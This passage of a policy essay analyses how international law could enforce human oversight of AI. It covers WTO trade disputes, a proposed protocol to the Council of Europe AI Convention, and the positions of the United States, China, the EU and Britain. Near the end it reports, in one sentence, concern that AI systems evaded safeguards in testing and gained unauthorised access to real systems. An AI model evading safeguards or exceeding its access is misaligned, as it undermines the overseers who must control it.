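They conclude that import controls based on agreed standards would probably be legal if the controls reduced the risks from AI. But they were considering threats to people's lives. A ban on the hiring service would protect fair treatment at work, so a state might have to defend the ban on grounds of public morals. The state would also have to show that human review helps, and the evidence on that is mixed. The other side could argue that the duty on employers is a less restrictive alternative.

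In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles. They accepted the ban's aim but objected, among other things, that it excluded shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods simply because the country had no certificate. A ban on every AI service from an uncertified state would invite the same complaint from a seller whose AI had good human oversight. Letting that seller prove that its oversight was adequate would answer the complaint, but would also remove some of the pressure on its government.

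In 2005, judges at the World Trade Organization ruled on an American ban on online betting, which Antigua and Barbuda had challenged because it kept out Antiguan websites. They found that the United States could defend such a ban on moral grounds but had not shown that it applied the same rule to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. A state that required human review from foreign hiring services but exempted its own small firms could lose for the same reason.

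The third dispute, decided in 2012, concerned labels for dolphin-safe tuna. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade favours rules based on international standards, and Trager and colleagues expect their proposed organisation to supply such standards. But the judges refused to treat a regional agreement as an international standard-setter because new members could join only by invitation. The AI Convention has a similar rule for states that did not negotiate it, so a standard written under it might get no special weight against a complaint from India or China.

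It is unclear which trade rules apply to AI. The agreement on technical barriers covers goods, and the World Trade Institute considers it an open question whether it also covers AI, though governments have already notified AI measures to its committee. A country's obligations under the agreement on services depend partly on which sectors it promised to open. According to Soprana, it is uncertain how those rules, negotiated in the early 1990s, apply to AI. A charge on foreign services may have become easier to introduce because the WTO's moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions lapsed in March, according to Digital Watch (2026). A separate digital trade agreement could still prohibit such charges for the countries that join it.

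Governments that enforce the minimum may fear retaliation more than losing a legal case. The WTO has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges. A state that loses a case can therefore often leave it unresolved by appealing. An outsider with a large market can also respond without going to the WTO, as the United States did over the minimum tax. Agence Europe's *Digital and tech industry urges Donald Trump to oppose European AI regulations* reports that technology companies have already asked the US government to "assertively engage foreign governments" to deter AI policies that weaken American leadership.

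Trade agreements can also help spread a minimum. According to Meltzer, some recent ones provide for cooperation on AI standards and mutual recognition. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes a digital agreement that Southeast Asian countries are negotiating to bring their AI policies closer together. Two states could, for example, agree to accept each other's tests of hiring services. But if one tests carelessly, mutual recognition gives its sellers easy access to the other's market.

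### What a protocol to the Convention would have to add

A protocol, a separate treaty attached to the Convention, could add the firm duty of human oversight and the means of enforcement that the Convention lacks.

| What the protocol could require | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|
| A person with a limited caseload and the power to overrule reviews certain decisions, such as rejections of job or benefit applications | The measures an inspector can check |
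| The duty covers private companies, with no option to choose "other appropriate measures" | Norway's declaration under the Convention |
| Users must meet the same standard wherever the AI service comes from | The outsider clause in shipping |
| A seller from an outsider state can show that it meets the standard | The WTO's shrimp ruling |
| Each party carries out a minimum number of unannounced tests and shares the results | Port inspectors' shared database |
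| Other parties can stop accepting a party's certificates without its consent | American checks on foreign airline supervision |

The minimum number of tests is meant to stop companies from favouring the party that inspects least, an equivalent of port-shopping. The protocol would also need an exception for systems shown to do better without a human reviewer.

Supervision inside AI laboratories would fit better in a separate agreement. The Convention largely exempts research and development, and chip controls would need the cooperation of the few countries that make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Stauffacher thinks most countries will accept binding rules on extreme risks only if they also get access to the technology. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2025) calls for the EU to lead a new body, while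 the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) would give the United Nations the central role.

Under the Council of Europe's usual procedure, its Committee of Ministers would appoint a group to draft the protocol. The Committee would consult the Parliamentary Assembly and then vote on the text. Adoption would require the support of two thirds of those voting and a majority of all members. States outside the organisation have no vote, but they could help with the drafting. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Argentina, Australia, Mexico and others did so for the Convention itself.

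The protocol would bind only the states that ratified it. A government that opposed a right to human review in the Convention could stay out instead of weakening the text, though its companies would then face the conditions for outsiders. Negotiators would also have to decide how many ratifications to require. If five were enough, five small states could bring the protocol into force without giving foreign sellers much reason to comply. Shipping treaties often count tonnage as well as states. MARPOL, for example, needed 15 states with at least half of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage. An AI protocol could similarly require the ratifying states to account for a given share of the world's imports of digital services before it took effect.

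A protocol on human oversight would take years to negotiate. Negotiators began work on the second protocol to the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention in 2017, and it opened for signature in May 2022. At that pace, an oversight protocol begun in 2027 would open in 2032. Governments that want to act sooner could write the same requirements into their purchasing contracts, which is how the United States spread the software bill of materials.

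## Which states would have to agree, and where do they stand?

Genschel and Plümper call the smallest group of states that can make a rule worthwhile the critical mass. For AI oversight, that group depends on what the rule covers. A rule that protects people applying for jobs or benefits needs states with many customers, while a rule on what happens inside AI laboratories needs the states where the laboratories are, or the states that control the laboratories' supplies.

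### Developers, customers and chips

| | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 |
| Share of known AI supercomputing power, early 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | about 5% |
| Economic output, 2024 | $29 trillion | $19 trillion | $19 trillion |
| Population | 340 million | 1.4 billion | 450 million |

Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted the models, and the research group Epoch AI estimated computing power from the supercomputers it could identify. Both figures are more than a year old, and Chinese companies may disclose less than American ones, but the gap is too wide for these limitations to explain. American and Chinese institutions produced 55 of the 58 models in the table, so a rule on laboratories that left out both countries would miss almost all the leading developers.

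The EU has far more weight as a customer. Its AI Act imposed a duty of oversight on local users without waiting for other states to do the same, so a single large market may be enough for that kind of rule.

Control over chips is more dispersed. Nvidia, an American company, designs most advanced AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them, mainly in Taiwan. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, which gives the Netherlands influence out of proportion to its size. But ASML depends on American components, and the United States has pressed the Dutch for years to restrict sales to China. A chip agreement would be hard to run if the United States opposed it.

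### What Washington rejects and what it has agreed with Beijing

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that a year later Western leaders and their aides still saw Washington as reluctant to deal with AI's risks. In it, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, says he heard Trump saying that only beating China mattered.

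At home, the Trump administration has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models before release, according to the legal site Lawfare. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in September, at a meeting with Trump, top executives signed an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation.

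The United States accepts human oversight of AI in its own agencies but could still refuse a treaty that requires it. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to ensure human oversight of "high-impact" AI, including systems that largely determine access to government benefits, and to give people a way to appeal. This resembles the duty that the Convention's negotiators dropped.

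Trump has also discussed human control with China's president, Xi Jinping. In September 2026 the two agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

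Bessent said at one point that the agreement covered "any military decisions" made by AI, and at another that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. If a general ordered an air campaign and software then selected 200 targets a day, the second version would allow it because a person started the campaign. The first would require a person to take part in choosing each target. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

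In an older understanding, from November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They announced no inspections, and it is hard to imagine either country opening its nuclear command systems to the other. The promise may hold anyway, because neither leader has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. It is therefore a poor guide to civilian oversight, where firms and governments save money by removing people.

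### China's world body and its objection to clubs

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and calls for developing countries to have more say. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. China has emphasised sharing technology and closing the gap between rich and poor countries. It would probably regard a group that banned imports from uncertified states as one of the exclusive groups it opposes.

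Chinese experts have been more specific about control than these diplomatic texts. The World Internet Conference, whose contributors include staff of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, recommends setting capability thresholds in advance for the riskiest systems and giving humans the option to take them over or shut them down. The recommendation shows that people close to the Chinese industry find such measures acceptable, though it does not represent any government's position.

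Chinese law also gives individuals some protection. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, a person can refuse a decision that significantly affects her if software alone made it. EU data protection law gives people a similar right, with exceptions. A benefits office could try to avoid either law by having an official click "approve". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in the EU by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. It is much less clear how often people in China use their right and whether officials there respect it.

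The United States, China and the EU each have some domestic rule that keeps people involved in important decisions. The rules cover different things, and the American one applies only to federal agencies. But a modest common minimum for decisions about individuals might require less legal change than the governments' public disagreements suggest. Getting them to accept outside checks on whether they follow it would be harder.

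### The EU has the strictest law, and Britain is waiting

The EU is the only party to the Convention so far and has the most detailed law on human oversight. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, joined the leaders of 20 countries in signing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), declaring that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". But the EU has postponed its own oversight duty until December 2027. Until the duty takes effect, European negotiators cannot point to a working example, and other governments can watch whether the EU postpones it again.

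Britain has become one of the most active supporters of an international rule. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which China signed. But by November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was urging countries to rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

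Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham's government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from parliament for stronger rules at home. In the assurance game, this is the position of a state that would keep a strict rule if enough others did, and the danger is that every state waits. A British law of 2025 allowed companies and public bodies to use fully automated decisions more widely, although people can still ask for a human to intervene. Britain could act without waiting for the G20 by ratifying the Convention.

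### What the live proposals would require

Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept from criminals and other bad actors.

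The first aim is close to human oversight, but it is not yet a rule. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those standards will matter more than the principle. In 2019, when Trump and Xi were both in office, the G20 adopted AI principles that mentioned the capacity for "human determination", so a compact that repeated this in stronger language would change little.

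The G20 cannot make binding law, but governments have used it to start or endorse several agreements that lasted, including Basel III, the campaign against bank secrecy and the minimum tax. The United States supported all three at the time. The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a text it disliked. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs the support of both.

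On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set a tighter timetable, calling for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that humans must keep control over life-and-death decisions, and repeated his call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

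Guterres can propose a framework but cannot make states join one. The United Nations does have a way to bring in poorer states, which a club of rich countries lacks. At the Barbados summit, participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. If governments made access depend on keeping to the rules, the pools would reward states for joining, much like the rewards Ho and colleagues suggested. The summit's proposals did not include that condition.

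The Paris Call of 9 November is the only one of these initiatives that both governments and AI companies have signed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, although early news reports counted six countries and ten companies. The list includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or the American and Chinese governments.

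The signatories promise to build a common framework for testing advanced models and to publish the results that are not sensitive. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers commit to having a way to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment covers the laboratory work that the Convention mostly leaves out. An assessor could test a shutdown mechanism, but not whether a company would use it in time. The commitment also cannot cover copies of models that other people have downloaded.

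The Paris text sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Companies promise to comply strictly with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so a government with weak standards could keep them. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The declaration's value may lie in the testing methods, because states cannot agree on a limit until they can measure the same thing.

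### Could a coalition do without the largest states?

The EU, Japan, Britain and Canada together have an economy about as large as that of the United States. The Dutch Treaty Database lists all four as signatories of the Convention, but their support for the other texts is uneven.

| | The Convention | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed | No | No |
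| China | No | No | No |
| EU | Ratified | Yes, through the Commission's president | No, but three members signed |
| Britain | Signed | No | Yes |
| Japan | Signed | No | Yes |
| Canada | Signed | Yes | Yes |

The Call for Control column shows who had signed when the president of Finland published the call, and other leaders could still sign. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are on both that list and the Paris one. The governments on the two lists broadly agree that people should control AI, but they have not yet all backed a single text.

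Suppose a coalition of states admitted only AI from developers that properly supervised their own laboratories. Suppose also that an American developer made $10 billion a year in profit, a quarter of it in the coalition's markets. If the supervision cost $1 billion, the developer would pay it rather than lose $2.5 billion. But if it expected the supervision to delay its next model and cost it $4 billion in sales, it would leave those markets. A coalition can therefore impose a rule on foreign laboratories only if complying costs them less than its market is worth to them.

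If developers left, they would also hurt the coalition, whose companies and public services would lose some of the best AI systems. Developers know this, which makes their threats to leave more credible, but they do not always mean them. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive spoke of leaving the EU, then withdrew the remark within days.

Requiring local employers to review decisions avoids most of this problem, because an American seller does not have to change how it builds its next model. The coalition could adopt such a rule even if the United States and China never joined.

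The opposing view is that a large state will interfere with such a coalition. The United States won an exemption from the global minimum tax, helped stop the shipping carbon price and reportedly opposed binding language on human involvement in the Convention. In August 2025 Trump also threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. Coalition members could not easily replace those chips.

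American pressure would do the most damage to a rule on laboratories. The minimum tax still covers thousands of companies from other countries, but a laboratory rule that exempted American developers would leave out 40 of the 58 models in the first table. A duty on local employers is harder to undermine with an exemption because, like the host country's top-up tax, it applies to activity in the government's own territory. The United States could demand that other countries repeal the duty, but it would then be asking them to change how their own employers treat applicants.

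The United States' ability to stop a standard also depends on the forum. It could block a text outright in the G20, but it has no vote on whether the Council of Europe adopts a protocol. There it would have to pressure individual governments, as it did over shipping. That pressure worked on states that mostly cared more about access to America than about the carbon price, but it might fail with governments that care more about the AI standard.

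The coalition looks strong enough to set rules on decisions about its own residents, but not on laboratories. For laboratories, the smallest useful group may be just the United States and China. Two governments can negotiate more easily than 30, and these two have already opened a channel. But each would need to know what the other's developers were doing. Analysts warned after the September summit that competition would get in the way, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

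### Would a disaster change their minds?

Several of the older agreements followed a disaster. The sinking of the Titanic led to the first SOLAS treaty within two years, though the First World War kept it from taking effect. The failure of Herstatt Bank in 1974 led central bankers to set up the Basel Committee, but they took another 14 years to agree on a capital standard. The 2008 financial crisis led to Basel III more quickly, partly because the Committee already had a standard to revise.

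The Amoco Cadiz shows how a disaster can speed up existing work. In early March 1978, eight North Sea countries signed a memorandum on inspecting working conditions aboard ships. The tanker ran aground two weeks later, and public anger pushed governments to extend the inspections to safety and pollution, which led to the Paris MoU. A government that wants to use a future AI disaster in this way would need a draft agreement ready before it happens. The pattern may look stronger than it is, because these examples are all successes and disasters that led to no agreement are easier to forget.

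The signatories of the Call for Control are alarmed that AI systems have evaded safeguards during testing and gained unauthorised access to real systems. In late November attackers hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that they had used AI tools. The government responded mainly with better cyber defences, though Burnham also used the attack to argue for wider action. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the AI Security Institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

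The US government has drawn a different lesson from cyberattacks. Bessent blamed "dangerous" Chinese models and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The effect of a crisis would therefore depend partly on who seemed responsible. An accident that could have happened anywhere, like the sinking of the Titanic, gives rivals a shared reason to be careful, but an attack that one blames on the other may make both less willing to slow down.

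A spectacular failure would probably also lead to rules on the most powerful systems rather than on ordinary decisions. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned after its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using software that flagged applicants as risky. The scandal led to inquiries and reforms in the Netherlands, but two and a half years after the resignation the Convention's negotiators took the right to human review out of their draft.
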